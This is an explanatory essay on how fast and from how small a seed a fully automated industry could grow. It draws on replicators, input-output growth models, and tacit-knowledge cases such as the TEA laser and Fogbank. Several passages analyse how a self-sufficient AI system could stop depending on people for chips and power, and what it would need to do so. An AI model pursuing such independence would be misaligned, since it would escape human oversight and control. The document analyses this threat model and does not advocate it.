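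The smallest and simplest bacteria are not the fastest to reproduce. *Mycoplasma genitalium* needs 16 hours to double, while *E. coli*, which is larger and has about eight times as many genes, doubles much faster. Extra genes can speed up growth, and so can better food. *E. coli* can make all its own amino acids, but it grows faster when the medium supplies them. *Prochlorococcus* divides about once a day. It is a fairer comparison for a closed industry than *E. coli* in a flask, because it has to build everything from minerals and gases.

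Fast growth also ends quickly. If a single *E. coli* kept doubling every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but in practice they run out of food. Sunlight also limits how fast organisms that depend on it can grow, however small they are. Sunlight typically averages 200 watts per square meter of ground, or about 17 megajoules a day, and a kilogram of dry living matter stores about 20 megajoules. If organisms store 5 percent of the light, a layer with one kilogram of dry matter per square meter needs over three weeks to double.

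A bacterium's doubling time is how long it takes to make another bacterium, so we can infer little from it about how long bacteria would need to produce a lathe or a power station. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that bacteria may be too simple to bootstrap complex machines, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double in number in days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. They imagine replicators that multiply and then switch to building more complex machines, either by instinct or on instructions from an AI. They also note that nobody can program a fruit fly, because there is no code its brain would follow.

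These examples support the claim that something with a brain can copy itself in days. They are much weaker evidence that an industry could do the same, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and their bodies contain no metal parts or computer chips.

### Drexler's molecular assembler

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed combining the small size and speed of cells with the wide range of products of a factory. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described an assembler, a programmable machine of molecular size that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. Ordinary chemistry lets molecules collide at random. He argued that with enough control over position, assemblers could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.

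Drexler estimated copying time by dividing the number of atoms in an assembler and its computer by the number the assembler places each second. A billion atoms placed at a million per second take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. This is close to the doubling time of a fast bacterium, but the atom count and the placement rate are both assumptions. He also pictured the first replicators floating in a container of suitable chemicals. Like JCVI-syn3.0, they would depend on someone to supply the chemicals they need.

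Freitas and Merkle surveyed the designs that followed, along with larger machines, and listed 137 properties in which replicators can differ. One important choice is where to keep the instructions. In Merkle's *broadcast architecture*, an outside computer sends the same commands to many assemblers at once. Each assembler can be simpler because it doesn't carry a full description of itself, and it stops when the signal stops. Merkle and Freitas also designed an assembler made mostly of carbon and hydrogen, so it needs far fewer kinds of material. These designs, none of which has been built, make parts closure easier by giving up information closure.

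### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such assemblers were impossible. He first explained that they would have to replicate because one assembler would be too slow on its own. Placing a billion atoms a second, it would need 19 million years to build 12 grams of carbon, which contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. He then raised two objections, and added two more in an exchange with Drexler that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003.

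Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where the bond forms, and an assembler would have to control all of them to control the reaction. He argued that there isn't room for that many fingers, because the fingers are made of atoms too. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, and the structure around it would limit where the atoms could go. Ribosomes and enzymes also make precise structures without fingers.

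The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom will bond to the tool and stay there. This is clearly a danger, but a tool can release a molecule that binds more strongly to the product. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used a microscope tip and a voltage to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom on a cold silver surface.

Smalley next took up the comparison with ribosomes. He said that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel or silicon crystals. An assembler that relied on enzymes and ribosomes would therefore be limited to roughly the materials found in living things. Drexler answered that he had cited biology only to prove that molecular machines exist, and that the advanced machines he had in mind would work without water or enzymes.

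Smalley's last point was that Drexler's approach gave up the enzymes that make the biological version work. An enzyme surrounds the molecules and guides many atoms through the reaction together. Pushing two molecules together mechanically gives far less control, so they may react in some other way. He thought Drexler would need something that could do an enzyme's job outside water, and he knew of nothing that could. Drexler relied on calculations for particular reactions and on the rigidity of his proposed tools.

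Drexler and Smalley agreed that cells build things from molecular instructions, but disagreed about how wide a range of products that kind of machine could make. If Smalley was right, microscopic replicators are still possible, but they can't make a general industry by themselves. Drexler answered Smalley's finger objections fairly well, since they concerned a design he hadn't proposed. Smalley's last point was harder to dismiss, because only experiments could show whether a large enough set of mechanical reactions would work reliably. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds that such systems might achieve.

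### What chemists have built since

Researchers have demonstrated several of the abilities an assembler would need. In 2003 a group in Osaka used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put atoms back, by mechanical contact alone. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group built a small assembly line from DNA, in which a walking molecule collected gold particles from three stations. Each station could be set to deliver or withhold its particle, so the line could make eight different products. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a track and joined three amino acids in the order it met them, though far more slowly than a ribosome does.

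Protein design, which Drexler suggested in 1981 as a first step toward molecular machinery, has advanced much further. Researchers can now design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and David Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

None of these machines makes its own parts. The DNA assembly line can't produce DNA, and the microscope that moves silicon atoms is enormous compared with its product. Nobody has built a nonbiological molecular machine that copies itself from simple chemicals, or one that can make a broad range of products.

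### Could AI take this route first?

Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to come after robot factories, although they allow that AI might develop it sooner. Cotra gives that possibility more weight. She told Lee it was plausible that self-sufficient AI would come first by "leapfrogging" robots. Very capable AI systems in a data center could direct people and robots in laboratory research that might produce small, partly biological replicators. They disagreed about how fast this could happen. Cotra found it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee didn't rule it out, but thought it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He pointed out that we have airplanes but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a real one.

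They traced part of this disagreement to a more basic one about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology. The history of the minimal cell offers some evidence for both views. Hutchison and colleagues could build a complete genome in less than three weeks, so better decisions about what to build might have saved years. Experiments on microbes are also much quicker and cheaper than experiments on factories. But the design based on existing knowledge failed, and the team needed new experiments to find out why. An AI that had read every paper would have lacked the same data. It might have chosen better experiments, but it would still have had to wait for the results.

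Even a successful biological replicator would leave most of the industrial base unbuilt. A self-sufficient AI would also need chips and power plants, and no known organism makes anything like a modern chip. The replicators would have to build the machinery for a chip industry or grow some new kind of computer that could run the AI. Until then, the AI would depend on people for its hardware, however fast the replicators multiplied.

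## How fast a closed economy could grow

Government statistics are a better guide than bacteria to how fast mines, steel mills and chip plants could grow, because statisticians record what each industry buys from every other and how much equipment it owns. Von Neumann had already worked out how to calculate a growth rate from such data.

### Von Neumann's growth model

Von Neumann published his growth model in German in 1937, eleven years before his lecture on self-reproducing machines. The model treats an economy as a list of recipes that turn goods into other goods. These are similar to the recipes used to find the smallest seed, but they include quantities and times. He assumed that natural resources and labor were unlimited, so only the recipes could limit growth. The *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it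 makes.

Take an invented economy that makes only machines and buildings. A plant that turns out one machine a year contains one machine and two buildings. A crew that puts up one building a year needs one machine, and it works outdoors, so it needs no building. To make m machines and b buildings a year, the economy must own m + b machines and 2m buildings. If both stocks are to grow at the same rate g, then

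m = g(m + b)

b = g(2m)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 = g + 2g², so g is 1/2 and b equals m. An economy with 100 machines and 100 buildings would put half its machines in plants and half with crews, and make 50 machines and 50 buildings a year. New machines start work at once, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.693/g, or about 1.4 years.

Wear and material use slow growth. If a tenth of all machines and buildings wear out each year, g falls to 0.4. If each industry also uses up a tenth of its own output as materials, g falls to 0.35, and doubling takes two years.

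The economy also needs the right mix of machines and buildings. With 150 machines and 50 buildings, it has room to make only 25 machines a year and has to put up more buildings before it can reach its full rate.

### Leontief's tables

A real economy has millions of products, so economists group them into industries. Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what these industries buy from one another. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize for war.

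Each column of the table is a recipe in dollars. If carmakers sell $500 billion of cars and buy $25 billion of steel, the entry for steel in the car column is 0.05. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. With all output reinvested, the whole economy has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and K the equipment and buildings it has to own. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, the equation becomes

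(I − A − D)⁻¹Kx = (1/g)x

Multiplying the list x by the matrix on the left changes its scale but not its proportions. Such a list is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor, here 1/g, is its eigenvalue. In the example without wear or materials, the eigenvalues are 2 and −1. The eigenvalue −1 would require negative output of one good, so the answer comes from the largest, or dominant, eigenvalue, 2, which gives g = 1/2. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that tables like these have one dominant eigenvalue with a mix of positive outputs for every industry.

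### The result for American industry

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (revised May 2026). He used American tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries and about $34 trillion of equipment and structures, including the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry depends on.

He then replaced the workers with robots and AI. Each robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and does the physical work of about four people. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of a data center, and does the mental work of about 130 people. Every other production method stays as it was in 2017.

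The table gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets:

| How hard plants run | Free labor | Robots and computing at expected cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity on existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock, as in wartime | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
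| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

The last row is a theoretical limit, since machines need maintenance and furnaces need to cool. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows.

Robots and computing make little difference at the expected cost, because they are cheap compared with the plants they work in. But the computing cost is very uncertain, because it depends on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. By Binder's figures, computing costs about $1,100 a year for each worker replaced. At ten times that, it would still cost far less than the $70,000 a year that Binder allows for the worker, but at a hundred times, which is within Carlsmith's range, it would cost more.

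Binder next doubled the amount of equipment that mining and fossil fuels need, to allow for poorer deposits and a gradual change of energy source. This lowered the wartime rate from 0.79 to 0.70. He then added average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which lowered it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. With plants running as they do now, the rate after both adjustments was 0.45.

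A delay matters because the economy could have used the same materials for something that worked immediately. In the equations, a delay of L years has the same effect as multiplying the resources a structure needs by e^(gL). At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a six-month delay is equivalent to every building needing about a third more resources. Builders add materials gradually, so a year of construction leaves the materials unused for about six months on average.

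The fastest-growing economy looks very different from today's:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | none listed | 1.4% |
| Data centers | none listed | 0.5% |

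The result doesn't depend much on the country. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 wealthy countries, using coarser tables. The rates ran from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considered faulty.

### Getting there from today's economy

A real economy would start with the wrong mix, like the economy with too few buildings. The United States has plenty of houses, shops and offices but makes too little machinery for rapid growth. Binder modeled the change with 71 broader industries, keeping total consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity takes the longest of the key industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Binder estimates that it would double in about four years and again in another two, while yearly robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens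 of millions.

Tearing down existing buildings for reuse would save a few months at most. People are using most of them, and houses contain little that a factory needs.

A simpler version of the model treats the automated industry as separate, with the old economy feeding it a share s of its output. If that industry needs k dollars of equipment per dollar of yearly output, its output matches the old economy's after

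t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

With 13 percent of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, this takes about five years. With 0.1 percent it takes about twelve. Cutting the starting investment by a factor of 130 adds only seven years, but the formula assumes that the smaller industry is just as productive per dollar as the larger one.

### Faster methods and slower energy

The 2017 methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and equipment can pay for itself over decades. Binder also asked what would happen if an automated industry could choose among existing and past methods. Eliminating offices, canteens, driver's cabs and payroll departments raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 in a version with more detailed construction delays. The industry could also bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since there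 is little point in making a machine last 30 years if the economy will be a billion times larger by then.

A closed economy could also go back to older methods. For 70 years, manufacturers have replaced workers with equipment, so they now need more equipment for each unit of output. If labor had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's. When Binder let a computer pick the best methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, and added the other changes, the growth rate reached 1.7 to 1.8 per year. His overall range is 1 to 2 per year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

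I put less weight on these figures than on the first calculation, because only 97 of the 398 industries could be compared across the years, and some of those comparisons use inflation-adjusted prices instead of tons or kilowatt-hours.

Energy may also limit growth. For any industry, the growth rate can't exceed 1/T, where T is the time the industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself. With today's solar panels, T is about 1.6 years for electricity, so nothing that relies on them can grow faster than 0.64 per year. No other industry Binder examined limits growth nearly as tightly.

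This makes the figure of 0.59 look somewhat optimistic. Doubling the equipment needed for mining and fossil fuels only lowered the rate to 0.70. But when *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy without fossil fuels, at costs projected for 2030, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, before any construction delays. The batteries hold only four hours of power, which isn't enough to last a night, as one reader pointed out and Binder accepted. Oil could not fill the gap for long, because about 1,500 billion barrels remain and building an economy five times as large with present methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. An economy that could keep expanding with present technology would therefore probably take closer to two years than one to double, as Binder says of an economy without fossil fuels.

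Better panels could loosen this limit a great deal. Binder sketched a solar cell on thin plastic film, rolled out over the ground like farm sheeting and built to last one year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After accounting for the factories and the time to build them, he estimated that the energy supply could double in about 16 days. This limit applies only to energy, and the design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could be slower to double.

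### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) estimates a doubling time of about a year using two much simpler methods. Both methods assume present physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

One method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Robots would still have to replace the human labor, which accounts for roughly half the cost, but factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar thought better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, and they settled on an estimate of a year or less.

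This shortcut works only if mines, power stations and builders produce about as much per dollar of equipment as factories do. Using the input-output tables avoids that assumption.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of an existing factory, whose cost is spread over perhaps ten years. To double every year, the robots would have to build new factories, at about ten times that yearly cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raised the estimate to between one and two years. They then lowered it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

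They trusted this method less, and called the whole piece a rough research note. At the end of their appendix, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is longer than their headline figure. They also credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

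Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience. Across the economy, costs have tended to halve with about every three doublings of production. If the same held for robots, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take half a year each, and so on. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so something else must eventually limit growth. They note that factories or power plants might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

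### Why the growth rate does not reveal the smallest seed

*The AI Industrial Explosion* presents its growth rate as the maximum for any economy that uses these methods, including one built from scratch. For an economy built from scratch, this is true only once it is large enough to use them.

The equations assume constant returns to scale, which means that half the inputs always make half the output. The growth rate g therefore depends only on the proportions in x, and multiplying x by any number leaves g the same. In the two-product example, an economy with a tenth of a machine and a tenth of a building would grow at 0.5 per year, just like one with a million of each. Under these equations, a billionth of the American economy would grow as fast as the whole.

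A thousandth of the $34 trillion in Binder's tables is $34 billion. If 6.4 percent of that went to electronics, it would be about $2.2 billion, roughly a fifth of the ten billion dollars Ellery estimates for a modern chip plant. A fifth of a chip plant makes no chips, but the equations assume it makes a fifth as many as a whole plant. If size didn't matter, this miniature economy would catch up with today's capital stock after ten doublings, or about twelve years at 0.59 per year. But it would first have to import its chips or grow until it could afford the plant.

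The minimum size of plants therefore has to come from engineering. A planner can calculate a closed industry's doubling time from its growth rate, but still has to find out how large the industry must be before it is closed.

### What else the tables leave out

Full automation is the assumption that does the most work, since any tasks left to people would eventually limit growth.

The averages in the tables can also hide shortages. One industry may combine a product that anyone can make with one that only a few plants in the world can make, and a growing economy may need much more of the difficult one. Readers of Binder's series raised this problem with advanced chips, because the machinery for making them takes a long time to build. He replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more plants at once can make up for long delays. But he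 accepted that he might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

Averaging industries together can also make growth look slower. With 45 industries instead of 398, the American rate with free labor drops from 0.61 to 0.54, because the coarser table mixes industries that need little equipment with others that need a lot. Entries in dollars also track physical quantities, such as tons and kilowatt-hours, only while prices stay fairly steady, and prices would change enormously in an economy that made 16 times as much machinery.

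The model also leaves out foreign trade. American factories use many imported parts, and the calculation assumes that American industry could make these with the average mix of inputs it uses for similar products. This is reasonable for steel, but if no American plant makes a particular chip, the table only has the inputs for other chips. Similar results for other countries don't show that the assumption is sound, because their industries depend on imports too.

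### The economists' case for slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about one percent to American output over ten years. Binder objects that his estimate essentially assumes AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities.

In standard growth models, machines need workers, so adding machines to a fixed workforce brings smaller and smaller gains. Labor receives about two-thirds of economic output, the economist Anton Korinek said on the podcast Clearer Thinking. In a standard model with that share, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. If robots can do all the work, factories can make the workers as well as the machines, and the diminishing returns disappear. Korinek and Philip Trammell review the theory in *Economic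 Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), which Binder cites among the work consistent with his own result.

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey expects a modest and possibly short-lived boost. He told Info-Tech Research Group that computers never produced the sustained growth of 1920 to 1970, partly because they created fewer new products and industries than the car did. This is a sensible way to forecast the effects of a tool that people use, but it applies less to Binder's calculation, in which growth comes from making more of the same machines and needs no new products. The objection that new ideas are getting harder to find also applies less, for the same reason.

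Another objection is that as goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on services that machines may not provide, such as childcare, and these services hold back overall economic growth. Economists call this cost disease. Binder accepts the objection, but he is measuring physical output. The number of factories could double every year while GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output, grew much more slowly. Trammell told Epoch AI, a research group, that real GDP "is not a quantity", which is a good reason not to convert between growth in physical output and growth in GDP.

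People may also prefer to consume more and invest less. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. When Binder applied a standard model of how people weigh present consumption against future growth, the wartime rate fell from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, at which the economy would double every 2.2 years. He suspects that rivalry between countries would push investment higher. If two equal-sized countries could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

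Rivalry is also Binder's main answer to the possibility that governments will forbid or delay all this, because other countries could overtake one that held back. The argument is plausible, but the tables provide no evidence for it, and governments might find it easier to restrict a few chip plants than to police robots everywhere. Vasco Grilo writes in a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

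Forecasting growth for a particular year takes much more than a growth rate. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, projected 23 percent growth in world output for 2027 in its default scenario, and *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics* expressed astonishment at the figure. To produce such a forecast, the model has to include estimates of how investment improves AI and how quickly AI takes over people's tasks, whereas Binder's calculation starts after AI has taken over all of those tasks.

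## Knowledge that is not written down

Input-output tables show how much steel, machinery and electronics a chip plant buys, but not how people get the plant to work. Binder's growth calculation assumes this knowledge is available, and so does von Neumann's theory, in which the machine carries a complete description of itself. A real starting toolkit would have to rely on the documents industry has produced, and even a complete library of them would leave out a good deal of that knowledge.

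The missing part is *tacit knowledge*, the unwritten know-how of skilled people. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner ride away. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A more thorough library would give a seed the knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, but the seed would need some other way to acquire any skill that nobody can write down.

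### Seven laboratories and a laser

The classic evidence comes from physicists who wanted to copy a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

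Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Twice, people tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and they failed. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

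Some of this was secrecy between competing laboratories. A member of the Canadian group said that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Unlike tacit knowledge, withheld knowledge can be written down, so a library could include it if its contributors were more open.

But even helpful laboratories couldn't explain everything, because they didn't know which details mattered. One Canadian researcher saw that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, a part that everyone had thought insignificant. He noticed only because he had built lasers himself. Another researcher told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

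Incomplete knowledge can also make a job look harder than it is. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be extremely accurate. A British group found the electrodes impossible to make and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both versions worked perfectly well.

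Collins acknowledged that the device he chose probably illustrated unwritten knowledge unusually well, because it was new and few of the physicists could have learned the skills for it as students. His study also contains some evidence that people can rediscover what the documents omit. One British and one French laboratory built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did.

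Sometimes the delay is much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how well sapphire keeps vibrating. Western researchers did not repeat them until 1999, about 20 years later, after some years of trying. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Forgetting and relearning

A society can lose tacit knowledge if it exists only in people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that this could happen to knowledge of nuclear weapons design if designers stopped working and trained no successors. Anyone who resumed the work would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

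Their historical evidence is that copying took longer than inventing. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American design from a spy, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the Soviet Union was also rebuilding its industry after a devastating war.

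Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, estimate that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapon designers. The designers they interviewed insisted that even very large computer models did not replace human judgment. By then, American weapons laboratories were trying to write down what these people knew. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists at Los Alamos feared that without such a record, the country would be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years.

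The American government did lose one such skill. The agency responsible for the weapons made a material code-named Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by federal auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

In 2000 the agency considered an easier substitute, but rejected it because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It planned to build a new plant and spend two years relearning the process. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort by the laboratories and factories failed to meet the deadline. The first refurbished weapon was finished in September 2008, a year late, and the problems had cost $69 million. Of this, $22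 million went to fixing production, and the rest paid for developing a substitute after all and for keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a Los Alamos article discussed in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, traced the trouble to a missing impurity. The original process had depended on it without anyone realizing, and modern purification removed it. So better records of what the original workers thought they were doing would not have been enough.

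People disagree about what the episode proves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an agency spokesman denied that the agency had lost crucial skills. The auditors' account partly supports both sides. The agency had lost the knowledge, but it could have recovered it sooner if it had used the pilot plant as planned. Recovering the knowledge for this one material took years rather than decades, with the rest of American industry available to help.

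### Lee's vanished workforce

In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee asked her to imagine that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly calls much of this knowledge "local and illegible" and says engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience.

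Small gaps in knowledge could stop a chip plant because errors add up over many steps. Suppose that a chip goes through 500 steps and that a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each step goes right 99.99 percent of the time, about 95 percent of the chips work, but a new staff that gets each step right 99 percent of the time might produce fewer than one working chip in 100.

Lee's "decades" is an intuition, and we can't infer from the laser or Fogbank how long a whole industry would take to restart. Different teams could save time by relearning different steps at once. But in Lee's scenario only one industry has lost its workers, so the survivors could still buy chemicals and spare parts from people who know how to make them. A self-sufficient AI system might not have that advantage. Lee thinks other industries have the same kind of tacit knowledge, so an AI system that had to run all of them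 would face many such restarts at the same time.

### Training AI on the work

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. The knowledge would then not disappear with the workers, as it did when Fogbank's makers left. Unlike a skilled worker, a trained system can also be copied by anyone with the computing power.

For this to work, automation has to be profitable in every trade that matters. Lee doubted that it would be enormously profitable even in chip plants, because he expected machines already did most of the routine tasks and wasn't sure a plant without people would run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, which AI companies badly need. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that expertise might be the obstacle.

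The moderator, Clara Collier, raised the harder problem that there may be much less incentive to automate the many obscure trades that supply the chip industry. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

The work also has to leave a record that a machine can learn from. Collins is more pessimistic about this. According to Taber's (2013) review of one of his later books, Collins places an important form of tacit knowledge in society as a whole, where people can draw on it but machines can't. Language models are a partial counterexample. In 1974 Collins compared picking up tacit knowledge to learning a language, and AI systems have since learned to use language without anyone giving them a full set of rules.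 But they learned from an enormous amount of text. The feel of a sticking valve leaves no such record unless somebody adds sensors, and companies that guard their methods may not share the results.

Robots can learn some manual skills from examples. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a surgical robot had learned part of a gallbladder removal from recorded demonstrations. It completed all 17 steps without human help on each of eight pig gallbladders. The sample was small, and the organs were outside the body.

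Factory work provides a longer test. The robot maker Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding. The target was to place more than 99 percent of the parts correctly in each shift, with no human intervention. These are the company's own figures for one repetitive job. The forearm failed most often, and people did the repairs. Lee worries about this kind of problem, because if a robot needs a new elbow motor every week, the skilled work has only moved from the production line to the repair shop.

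### Relearning by trial and error

Cotra's other reply was that a capable enough AI wouldn't need training on every task. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by experimenting. She cited Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings, though you can't tell from a video how often a robot fails.

Some better evidence that practice works came in November 2025, when the company Physical Intelligence reported on a robot model that learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the amount of work the robots finished and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. But people had supplied many of the corrections, and mistakes in making coffee have minor consequences.

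Laboratory work is closer to tuning a factory. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had planned experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and lowered the cost of making one protein by 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals, and the laboratory already had equipment that could run thousands of tests at once and measure every result.

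Feedback is much slower in a chip plant. A silicon wafer can take about three months to pass through an advanced plant, so ten years would allow only about 40 consecutive full trials. Testing individual steps is faster, but it helps only if the staff already know which measurement predicts a good chip.

The last improvements to a process also need a large volume of production. The manufacturing engineer who imagined an automated core splitting off from the economy says that bad engineers often can't tell whether a change has helped. If a change halves a failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, a run of 100,000 parts will have, on average, five failures instead of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. A small system might not make enough parts for its staff to detect such an improvement.

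Cotra's reply therefore depends on more than intelligence. The machines have to survive the early mistakes, and the system needs instruments that show what went wrong and enough material to allow for waste. It also has to finish learning before its hardware wears out.

### A longer path or a larger seed

Missing tacit knowledge delays closure, and it can also enlarge the seed, because the seed must include enough hardware to last until the knowledge is relearned. AI Impacts estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. If relearning chip-making took 20 years and each chip lasted six, keeping computing power constant would require four sets of chips, assuming that the spares kept well in storage. If relearning took two and a half years, roughly the time from the opening of the Fogbank plant to the first refurbished weapon, one set would be enough.

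Equipment and material for the experiments would add to this weight. A cruder method could get around some of the gaps, as when the banister rail replaced the carefully shaped electrodes, but nobody can tell from the documents alone which shortcuts will work.

An AI system that learned the trades while human industry was still running would avoid most of this extra mass, since the skills would be part of its software. But AI Impacts points out that it couldn't be confident in those skills until it had tested them by actually making chips and maintaining a power grid. A reader objected that the group had overlooked obvious partial remedies, such as stockpiling chips or running fewer at a time, though running fewer would leave less computing power for solving the problem. The seed can stay small if deliveries continue until the system has learned and tested what it needs, but this makes the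 path longer. Stopping deliveries earlier makes the seed larger because of the missing knowledge.

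## What starting toolkit an AI system would need

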